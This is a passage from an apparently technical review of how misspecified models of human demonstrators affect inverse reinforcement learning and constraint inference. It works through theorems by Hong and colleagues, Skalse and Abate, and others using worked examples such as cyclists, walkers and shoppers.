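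The simulated agents obeyed the Boltzmann formula, so these results support the algorithm but don't test the demonstrator model. The 16 volunteers are better evidence because the formula didn't generate their behavior. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares, fixed the start and the goal, and limited the algorithm to constraints that ban squares. It found the obstacle but also banned the three spurious squares mentioned above.

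Deriving the nominal reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle probably helped a great deal. Matching the length of their average walk also sets β, so the learner's p was based partly on observations of unconstrained people in the same room. Such recordings could also serve as a direct control. A reward based on distance can capture how much of a detour people tolerate, but not a shared habit of veering to the right.

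The task was also easy to model. Crossing a room is quick and familiar, and the walkers can see everything that matters, so they have little chance to plan badly or act on false beliefs. The test shows that the standard model can work on real people when someone has calibrated it on the same task, but it gives little evidence of how well the model works when a learner has to guess the reward of people doing something difficult.

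McPherson and colleagues simulated a slippery floor, where each of the eight moves had a 10% chance of sending the agent in one of the other seven directions. They capped the chance of entering each banned state at 25%. Their sixth selection was the false constraint mentioned above, although there were still real constraints to find outside the area the demonstrations covered.

In partial defense of the standard model, the false constraint came last in the order of selection, after the gains had dropped off, so a user who stopped at the drop would have kept only real constraints. However, the order helps this much only when the demonstrator fits the model. For the commuter with the canal habit, the first constraint selected was false and had a large gain.

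### A linear bound on the error in the reward

Hong and colleagues give the most developed argument for optimism, though it concerns rewards rather than constraints. They point out that no model of human behavior will ever be perfect, so learning from people would be hopeless if tiny errors in the model could ruin the inferred reward. But if the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model, every improvement in the model helps.

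Write θ for the unknown numbers in the reward, such as the worth of reaching a goal. The true values are θ*, and the learner infers θ̂ by choosing the values that make the recorded actions most probable under its demonstrator model. To measure how wrong that model is, Hong and colleagues take the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and the model's predictions for the true reward, and average it over the states that the demonstrator visits. Call this average d. Their main theorem is

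E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × d,

where the left side is the squared error in the reward, averaged over possible datasets, and c is a positive constant. If the model's error d falls by half, so does the limit on the squared error in the reward.

The constant comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose curvature is c. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

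For a large dataset, the bound follows from a shorter argument than the paper's. The learner's estimate θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ*, and because the curve bends so sharply, θ* must fit worse by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² per recorded action. No predictions can be better than the demonstrator's real choice probabilities, and d is how far the model at θ* falls short of them, so θ* can't fit worse than θ̂ by more than d. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most d, which is the theorem.

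Suppose a cyclist can cross a river by ferry, which is worth 0, or by bridge, which is worth θ. The true θ is 1, and the learner considers values between −2 and 2. It assumes β = 1, but the cyclist's β is 0.8. At the true θ, the model predicts that the cyclist takes the bridge 73% of the time, but the cyclist takes it 69% of the time. The divergence is 0.0042 nats and c is 0.105, so the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.28. The learner actually infers θ = 0.8, so its mistake about β causes a modest error of 0.2.

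The theorem also assumes that exactly one reward fits best. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, since many rewards can often explain the same behavior, but they regard that ambiguity as a separate problem. They also define θ* as the reward inferred from the same data with the correct demonstrator model, so the bound excludes errors from small samples. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate object to the theorem's assumptions, and Hong and colleagues show that log-concavity can fail in a very simple case. On a three-by-three grid, moving up from the center is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

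### False beliefs and short sight

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. In the first, the demonstrator has false beliefs about what actions do. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, and to overestimate their control over chance events. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the outcome probabilities that the demonstrator believes in and those that the learner assumes (adding up the differences over all outcomes). Then

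d ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)².

For a myopic demonstrator with discount factor γ_D, when the learner assumes γ_L,

d ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_L − γ_D| / ((1 − γ_L)(1 − γ_D)).

Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, so the corollaries show that the damage can't jump suddenly as the bias grows from zero. But the limits can be very loose. The paper's gridworlds have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a true discount factor of 0.98. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.97, the second formula allows a divergence of 500 nats. A prediction that bad would be wrong by a factor of about 10²¹⁷, so the formula rules out almost nothing. Experiments are needed to show whether the damage is small.

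Hong and colleagues first ran such experiments on the choice between the nearby waypoint and the goal beyond the lava, using three grids of 8 by 4 cells. The goal was worth 3, and the agent slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of its moves. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, which it had to infer within a range of 1 to 4. One series of demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and so headed for the goal too boldly. Another series discounted the future too steeply.

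In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew no faster than in proportion to d. The size of the bias predicted this error less well than d did, which makes sense because a bias can mislead the learner only by changing what the demonstrator does. In one grid, false beliefs about slipping increased the reward error faster than in the other two, but they also changed the demonstrator's behavior more.

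The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The reward error again grew gradually with d.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a nearly optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitated human behavior. As the model came closer to the human players, both d and the error in the pad's position fell. The researchers saw no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error. They also ran a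 test in which they kept the model optimal and made the demonstrator gradually more human, and the results were similar.

These results are useful because the errors came from real players rather than from a formula the researchers chose, but they are narrow. The demonstrator standing in for a human was a single program trained on ten people, which blurs their individual habits. The experiments changed the model smoothly by mixing two behaviors in varying proportions, whereas a modeller who revises a theory of human behavior might fix one error and introduce another. The learner also had to infer only one number in every experiment.

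Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the reward rather than in the behavior of a machine that uses it. They explain that some environments amplify tiny differences between rewards, so the loss in performance can't be bounded without knowing where the machine will act.

### The negative theorem

In the same paper, Hong and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. It applies to any task with continuous actions (such as the angle of a steering wheel), any demonstrator model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small. There is always a possible demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward, and who is more likely to take the recorded actions than any others, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards exceeds half the largest squared distance between any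 two candidate rewards.

The proof constructs this demonstrator after looking at the data. It puts a tiny interval around each recorded action and raises the demonstrator's probability there, but only if the true reward is one particular θ* far from θ̂. Because the intervals are tiny, the overall distribution hardly changes and the demonstrator still counts as close to the model. The learner infers θ̂ because its model leaves out the intervals, which would make the recorded actions strong evidence for θ*.

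In the paper's illustration, the action is a number between 0 and 1. Low actions earn more reward when θ is near 0, and high actions earn more when θ is near 1. The learner sees a single action, 1, and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. The true θ is below 0.001, and only in that range is this demonstrator biased toward actions very close to 1.

Hong and colleagues think such demonstrators are unlikely in practice, because the bias falls on exactly the actions that happened to be recorded, while almost identical actions remain improbable. A driver would have to be strongly drawn to a steering angle of 12.00 degrees and indifferent to 12.01. Such jumps also violate log-concavity, which is why the negative theorem doesn't contradict the positive one. This is a fair defense against this construction, but it doesn't show that every harmful bias has to be so contrived. The shopper who discounts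 too steeply is an ordinary counterexample.

### Fitting β to the demonstrator

The Boltzmann model may be close enough with a better β, even if it is badly wrong with the standard β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had one of four colors and each color had a reward. To estimate β, they gave each simulated demonstrator four known rewards to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback for each. They then collected five more for a reward that the learner had to infer. Besides demonstrations, they tested comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better, and emergency stops.

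Each learner's score is its regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward works as well as acting on the true one and 1 if it works no better than acting at random. The comparison covers the default learner, the fitted learner and an oracle, which was given an exact model of how the demonstrator behaved.

In tests by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle when the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, even if their behavior was very noisy. Twenty pieces of feedback were enough to estimate β well, and the average error for demonstrations was 0.054.

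They also prove a result that helps explain why overestimating β is so harmful. If a person's choice falls short of the best one by some amount of reward, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × shortfall) under the true reward. For a shortfall of 2 units, this is 0.14 if the learner assumes β = 1 and 0.00005 if it assumes β = 5. At the higher value, a single such mistake is enough to make the learner all but dismiss the true reward, while a learner with a low β keeps more candidate rewards open.

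The more important test for the standard model used demonstrators with systematic biases, none of whom was Boltzmann-rational at any β. Besides myopia and optimism, Ghosal and colleagues simulated an "extremal" bias, in which people care too much about the most intense moment of an experience. Fitting β helped with this bias, as it did with myopia. When they combined the extremal bias and myopia in an appendix, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting this one parameter therefore removed about four-fifths of the avoidable regret, although the standard errors, between 0.08 and 0.12, are large relative to these differences.

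Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can approximate many known biases, and their results support this for two of the three biases they tried. To find out why, they compared the myopic and optimistic demonstrators with Boltzmann-rational ones. For myopia, the best β was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value fitted on one task carried over to another. For optimism, the best β varied more, and strongly optimistic or pessimistic demonstrators resembled no Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with any reward.

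One of their findings shows that a model can fit behavior well without allowing accurate inference of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann model matched the myopic demonstrator closely and β was stable across rewards. The learner still did worse than the oracle, because every candidate reward explained the behavior about equally well. A demonstrator this short-sighted hardly reacts to distant rewards, so the standard model cannot recover them from the behavior.

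The researchers also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the controls for demonstrating slippery. For each reward, they fitted β on data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the fitted β led it to rely less on the clumsy demonstrations.

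Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to use in practice because it requires people to adopt a reward that the researchers assign. Constraint inference has an advantage here because it usually takes the nominal reward as known. A user can therefore fit β from ordinary behavior where the unknown constraint doesn't apply.

That condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the patch on the floor is off limits, and walkers with β = 1 take the left aisle (11 metres) 73% of the time and the right aisle (12 metres) 27% of the time. If a user fits β to these walks while treating all three routes as open, the walkers look worse than random, because their average walk is 11.27 metres and choosing among the three routes at random would average 11. The best fit is then β = 0, which lowers p for the patch from 0.665 to 0.333 and the evidence for a ban from 1.09 to 0.41 nats per walk.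 Because the fit attributes the walkers' avoidance of the patch to randomness, the learner needs 2.7 times as many walks to reach the same conclusion. Fitting β to walks recorded without the obstacle, like those of Scobee and Sastry's volunteers, avoids this problem.

### Guarantees from 2026

Recent theory has improved the guarantees for learners whose model is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a form of maximum entropy IRL in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how far the predicted trajectories are from the demonstrator's real ones, again by KL divergence. Their theorem does not require that any reward explain the demonstrator perfectly. Once there are enough demonstrations, it has the form

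mismatch of the learned reward ≤ mismatch of the best available reward + a term that shrinks as 1/n,

up to constant factors, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier guarantees for such methods shrank as 1/√n, so reducing the second term to a tenth took a hundred times as much data. Now it takes about ten times as much. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same fast rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do substantially better on the weights when the model is correct and the environment is deterministic.

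This result is encouraging about how much data the learner needs, but it doesn't show whether the model is right. The first term stays the same however many demonstrations the learner sees, and "error in the weights" means distance from the best-fitting weights, which may not be the true ones. For example, suppose a learner knows the lengths of the commuter's three routes and has to infer how much she minds each minute of walking. She always takes the longest route, so the learner will become certain, at the speed the theorem guarantees, that she enjoys long walks, even if that is false.

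Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how well the learned reward works in other environments, which is closer to what a user needs. Their learner selects the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task. In a robotics laboratory, it might select a heavier object or a more slippery table. In one test with 100 random mazes, a version that selected mazes actively from the start needed 20 trajectories to do as well as a learner that went through the mazes in turn and used 100.

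In those experiments, the expert matched the learner's model. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues drop this assumption and let the expert behave as if it were pursuing a slightly different reward. Let ε be the expert's shortfall, which is how much worse it does than the best possible behavior under the true reward. They prove that, up to constant factors, the learned reward leads to a shortfall of at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data. With enough data, the learned reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert performs, but more demonstrations do not remove the remaining bias.

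That result is reassuring for someone who wants a machine to be as competent as the people it learned from. If the demonstrators do well by the true reward, a wrong model of them can't make the machine do much worse. An incorrect β is a special case, because a demonstrator with half the assumed β behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and rewards half as large. The limit on ε grows with the square of the relative error in β, so the limit for a 10% error is one twenty-fifth of the limit for a 50% error.

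The theorem covers only very small mismatches, however. The reward the expert seems to pursue must lie within 1/R of the true one, where R is the assumed inverse temperature times the largest feature size times H(H + 1), and H is the number of steps. Villin and colleagues' experiments used 100 steps, an inverse temperature of 20 and features of size at most 1, which makes R about 200,000. For a reward of length 1, the two could then differ by at most one part in 200,000. This is a worst-case condition, and the result may well hold for much larger mismatches, but the proof doesn't cover them.

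The expert must also seem to pursue the same reward in every environment, and that reward must be close to the true one. A wrong β meets this condition if the error is small enough, but the shopper's myopia doesn't. The market's true value is 10. To reproduce the shopper's choices with a discount factor of 0.95, the learner would have to value the market at about 0.7 from ten steps away and about 4.4 from two steps away. No single value fits both distances, and neither value is close to 10.

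## The case that small errors in the model can ruin the inference

The learner got the market's value wrong because it assumed a discount factor far from the shopper's, but much smaller errors can also ruin the inference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no error in the discount factor, not even 0.001, is small enough to be safe. Hong and colleagues' limit on the damage, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to the error. Both results are correct, because they differ in which rewards the learner considers possible and in how they measure an error in a reward.

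### When two rewards count as close

Skalse and Abate treat a demonstrator model as a function that turns every reward into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's actual function is g, and the learner assumes it is f. The learner is given the demonstrator's whole policy, without sampling error, so more data can't help it. It then picks a reward for which f produces exactly that policy.

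Hong and colleagues measured errors by the ordinary distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can misrepresent how serious an error is. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 can produce a large distance, but it never changes which of two policies earns more. Changing a reward of 0.001 for turning left to a penalty of 0.001 produces a distance of only 0.002, but it reverses the ranking of policies.

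They therefore compare rewards by how each one ranks policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when three operations can turn one into the other: multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

To see what potential shaping does, suppose a walker can go from the door straight to the desk, which earns 5, or go by way of a noticeboard, which earns 6 on the first leg and nothing on the second. (The layout comes from an appendix by Skalse and Abate; the numbers are invented.) Now add 90 to the first leg of the detour and take 100 off the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 100 one step later costs 90 now, so the detour is still worth 6 and the walker has no reason to change route. The change works like a loan whose interest rate exactly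 matches the borrower's impatience. In general, potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for moving from s to s' by

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 100 at the noticeboard and 0 elsewhere.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose a step onto ice gets the walker across 90% of the time, ends in a fall 10% of the time, and earns a reward of 1 either way. With these probabilities, changing the reward to −9 for getting across and 91 for falling keeps the average at 1, so every policy's expected return stays the same.

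The STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which Skalse had introduced with other colleagues, ignores all three operations. To remove the fair loans and fair bets, one replaces each reward with the shortest one, in Euclidean length, that they can turn it into. One then rescales both results to length 1, and the STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between them. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.

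The main argument for the STARC distance is that it limits the regret from following the wrong reward. Suppose a machine switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one. Its loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For at least one such switch, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so anyone who cares about the worst such loss has little choice about how to measure errors.

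### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if, for any true reward, every reward the learner might infer from g's behavior is within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that the inferred reward be within ε of the true one when f is correct, that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, and that f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to exactly those demonstrators who, whatever their reward, act as a Boltzmann-rational agent would for some reward within ε of their own. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same theory, this nearby reward may differ from the demonstrator's by about 2ε times the length of the standardized reward, not counting differences due to fair loans, fair bets and rescaling. For ε = 0.05,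 that is a tenth of the length.

The proof uses the fact that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the Boltzmann policy of some reward. The learner therefore always finds a reward that fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. The learner's error is the distance between that reward and the true one.

A wrong β passes this test with ε = 0 because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. β may even vary with the reward, as it would for someone who concentrates harder when more is at stake. If the learner has to get the whole ranking exactly right, this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann model is robust to.

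The learner that misjudged the cyclist's β thus got the bridge's value slightly wrong but ranked the policies correctly. This protection depends on ample data and on a reward that the learner can rescale. Ghosal and colleagues' learners, which had little feedback, did perform worse when β was too high, and a learner can't rescale a nominal reward that the user has fixed.

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if it only has to identify the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner can then use any demonstrator who gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of the mistakes. The best actions are judged by the learner's discount factor and its transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each next state. In the choice between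 the kiosk and the market, a shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 meets this condition, but one with 0.7 doesn't, because that shopper is more likely to choose the kiosk. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error by either standard.

### Small changes in the observed behavior

Suppose that for every reward, a demonstrator model predicts a policy within some small distance δ of the real one. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one, whatever the errors of this size, exactly when the model maps rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a slight change in behavior can lead to inferring a very different reward.

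No continuous model meets this condition for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward lead only to small changes in behavior, as in the Boltzmann model. The condition fails because people with weak preferences behave almost alike. At β = 1, someone who prefers the left aisle by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the right aisle by 0.01 takes the left one 49.75% of the time. Their behavior differs by half a percentage point, although their opposite preferences put them at the maximum STARC distance of 1. Weaker preferences make the difference in behavior even smaller.

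Skalse and Abate show that excluding very small rewards by fixing the reward's overall size isn't enough to solve the problem. For example, adding 100 to the reward for both aisles would leave the preference between them at 0.01. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that the counterexample is close to total indifference and that assumptions about the true reward could exclude it.

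The Boltzmann model does withstand small enough changes if we assume that the standardized reward, with loans and bets removed, has a length between two fixed limits. Rewards that rank policies differently then can no longer produce policies arbitrarily close together. The upper limit is needed because strong preferences can also hide information. Suppose one person values three routes at 0, −10 and −20, and another values them at 0, −20 and −10. They disagree about which route is second best, but both take the first route more than 99.99% of the time, so their behavior is almost the same.

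The theorem on small changes is the least worrying of the three negative results because it mostly affects people who would lose almost nothing from a wrong inference.

### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the walker at the noticeboard has a discount factor of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.92. The walker behaves identically with and without the loan, so the learner can't tell from this behavior which of the two rewards is the true one. At 0.92, however, the two rewards have different best routes. The repayment of 100 is discounted to 92, so the detour is worth 4 with the loan and 6 without it, while going straight is worth 5.

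If the learner's error is smaller, a bigger loan has the same effect. At an assumed discount factor of 0.901, borrowing 1,800 and repaying 2,000 also brings the detour down to 4. Since loans can grow without limit, they can dominate the rest of the reward, and lending instead of borrowing distorts the ranking in the opposite direction. The STARC distance between two such rewards approaches 1. The learner's inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, so Skalse and Abate can rule out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5.

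Their theorem covers every demonstrator model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. The only condition on the environment is that actions make some difference to what happens next. Judging the rewards by the walker's own discount factor doesn't help, because many rewards that rank policies differently at a discount factor of 0.9 would then fit equally well under the learner's model.

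Nobody can supply the exact rate at which people discount the future, which the theorem requires. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of this rate vary fairly widely. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are most impatient about short delays.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that for every true reward, there is another that produces the same behavior but ranks policies very differently. Any rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behavior, such as taking the simplest, will still give a badly wrong answer for some true reward. To avoid this, the learner needs prior knowledge that excludes one reward in each such pair, both as a possible true reward and as a possible answer.

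### Wrong transition probabilities

An error about the chances of different outcomes can change an action's average reward. Rewards of −9 for crossing the ice and 91 for falling average 1 if people fall 10% of the time, but 3 if they fall 12% of the time. Rewards of 11 for crossing and −89 for falling also average 1 at 10%, but −1 at 12%. Adjusting the two rewards can produce any average at 12% while keeping the average at 10% equal to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake about one action in one state is enough to rule out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5. The theorem also covers demonstrators with false beliefs, because their behavior depends on the probabilities they believe.

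The ice example is artificial because no observer would seriously consider that people earn 91 for falling. Skalse and Abate offer a less artificial one, a grid with a slippery floor and edges that wrap around. Someone who tries to move right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. The reward depends on the direction the person actually moves.

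Suppose one reward gives 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any movement with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, 1 for moving straight left and −2 for each leftward diagonal. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce identical behavior. On a floor with good grip, the first reward is highest for going right and the second is highest for going left.

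The learner can confuse these two rewards even if its demonstrator model is perfect. This causes harm when a robot uses the inferred reward on a different floor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the error can then reach 1, the maximum STARC distance, and that the same is true if the discount factor changes between learning and use. Villin and colleagues' method of choosing several environments for the demonstrations can reduce this ambiguity, since the same person's behavior on a floor with good grip would distinguish the two rewards.

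### Options the demonstrator never had

The loan and ice examples need rewards with large payments that cancel out. But a learner can also go badly wrong with an ordinary reward if it is mistaken about what the demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet with more peanuts, but the customer notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys that. A robot that assumes the customer compared both packets will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The commuter who didn't know about the courtyard would mislead a learner in the same way.

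Freedman and colleagues simulated a learner that was wrong about the choice set, meaning the options a person chooses among. They used four 20-by-20 grids, in which an agent had 35 steps to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Some cells contained lava. The goal was worth 2, and the learner had to infer how much the person minded lava and how much they minded each step. The simulated person picked the best trajectory from one set, and the learner interpreted it as a Boltzmann-rational choice from another. For each kind of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets per grid, which gave 24 cases.

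Regret here is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real choice set. It is negative when the mistake happens to push the robot's beliefs toward the truth. In the table, "best option" means the best option across both sets.

| Learner's choice set compared with the real one | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
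| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so these mistakes often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean in the last row is high because of rare cases with very large regret. The worst case had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of that mean. The worst cases in the two rows above had regrets of 1.2 and 1.6.

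The inference goes disastrously wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. In one example, the person had only two bad trajectories available and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The learner's set left out the rejected trajectory and contained several shorter ones with less lava, so the learner concluded that the person wanted to take long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth. With the rejected trajectory added to its set, the learner correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still thought they enjoyed taking longer.

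The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same trajectory from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. They suggest that learners should lean toward assuming too many options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely.

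Another of their experiments shows that this advice is risky when people overlook good options. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best of these was long and crossed some lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered one other trajectory, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including that one option led to a regret of 0.67. As Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, their random choice sets are not realistic, so the averages in the table don't show how often real learners would run into trouble.

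### Why the linear bound still holds

Hong and colleagues' theorem bounds the distance between parameters when the learner has exactly one best-fitting reward. Skalse and Abate instead study the ranking of policies, and they allow the learner to consider any reward.

The cyclist example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The ferry is worth 0 and the bridge is worth θ. Suppose the true θ is 0.05, but the cyclist slightly overestimates the climb and chooses as if θ were −0.05. At β = 1, the model predicts that the cyclist takes the bridge 51.2% of the time, but the cyclist actually takes it 48.8% of the time. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the error in θ to 0.15, and the actual error is 0.1. But the STARC distance is at its maximum, because the inferred reward favors the ferry. Acting on it loses 0.05 units of reward per crossing. That loss is trivial if one unit is a minute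 of the cyclist's time, but it is the entire difference in reward between the two options.

For a wrong discount factor, the range of possible rewards matters more. Suppose the learner knows everything about the walk past the noticeboard except the reward θ for the first leg. If the second leg earns r, the detour is worth θ + γr. To match the walker's behavior, the learner infers a θ that is wrong by

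(the walker's γ − the assumed γ) × r.

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.92 and r = 3, the error is −0.06. It is proportional to the error in the discount factor, consistent with Hong and colleagues' result. With the loan, r is −100 and the error is 2, enough to reverse the choice between routes. If r is also unknown, the learner can't tell which case it is in. The damage therefore depends on how large the delayed rewards are compared with the differences that decide the choice.

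A person crossing a room to reach a desk is close to Hong and colleagues' setting if their reward is distance plus one or two unknown weights. Decisions about saving or medical treatment look more like the loan, because they can involve weighing a large cost now against a large benefit later, and the choice may depend on a small difference between the two. A neural network that can assign a separate reward to every combination of state, action and outcome is closest to Skalse and Abate's setting, because its structure does not exclude the twins.

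Neither group's theorems establish how often inference goes wrong for realistic rewards, which is what a user would most like to know. Skalse and Abate sketch a way to find out. If a set of plausible rewards contains the true reward with 95% probability, the learner considers only rewards in that set, and the model is ε-robust on it, then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one at least 95% of the time. They don't carry out the calculation for any realistic set.

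More recent work has looked at which restrictions pick out a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the maximum-entropy model and first considers the case where the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known and fixed. In that case, comparing policies doesn't require the true reward, because every reward that explains the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of each action's observed probability is one such reward. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, the procedure still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's.

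For other uses, such as predicting behavior under new conditions, the paper has the user fix the reward of a reference action in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This can rule out the loan at the noticeboard. With Φ = 100 there and a discount factor of 0.9, the loan would lower the reward for standing still for one step by 10, and a user who knows that standing still has zero reward can reject the altered reward. For a given policy, the paper's formula for the inferred reward also varies smoothly with the discount factor, so a slightly wrong factor changes the result only slightly.

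The reference can come from other data too. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories with recorded outcomes but no recorded actions cut the squared error in the reward by 53% compared with relying on a reference action. The method works less well when the demonstrator almost never takes some actions, because it depends on the logarithms of their probabilities. Its guarantees also depend on the discount factor and the reference reward being correct. If walkers enjoy reading the notices and the user sets the reward for standing there to zero, the inferred rewards for walking to and from the noticeboard will be wrong, however many walks are in the data.

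## The case for modelling the demonstrator's biases

A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief in the demonstrator model can ruin an inference, and the obvious remedy is to replace it with the right one. If the learner used the shopper's real discount factor, for example, it would treat a trip that avoids the market road as almost no evidence of a ban. Supporters argue that psychologists have already described many departures from rational choice, so a learner shouldn't treat all of them as random noise.

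### Where a bias enters the calculation

Planning methods usually compute long-run value with a recursion called the Bellman update. It gives every state s a value V(s) and revises these values until they stop changing:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s' | s, a) × [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. The value of a state is thus the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen if the person takes the best action. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe biases as changes to single parts of this formula.

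| Part of the update | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Myopia | Use a smaller γ, or stop after a few updates |
| P | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by the exponential of ω times the outcome's value, and rescale |
| R | Loss aversion | Replace a gain r by ln(1 + r) and a loss of size r by −c ln(1 + r) |
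| max | Noise | Use a Boltzmann-weighted average of the actions |

With n = 2, someone who has a 10% chance of slipping acts as if it were 1.2%.

Loss aversion shows how such a change affects constraint inference. Suppose couriers can take a ramp or the stairs. The ramp is 3 minutes faster 70% of the time and 3 minutes slower otherwise, so it saves 1.2 minutes on average. A model that uses this average, with β = 1, predicts that 77% of couriers who are allowed to use either route will take the ramp. If the couriers are strongly loss-averse (c = 4), the ramp's value drops to −0.69 and only a third of them take it. If ten couriers in a row use the stairs, the first model multiplies the odds of a ban on the ramp by about 2.3 million, and the loss-averse model by 58.

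### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers what people want, what they believe and how they discount future rewards. They used hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + kd). Unlike exponential discounting, it can reverse a person's preference between two rewards as they get closer. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

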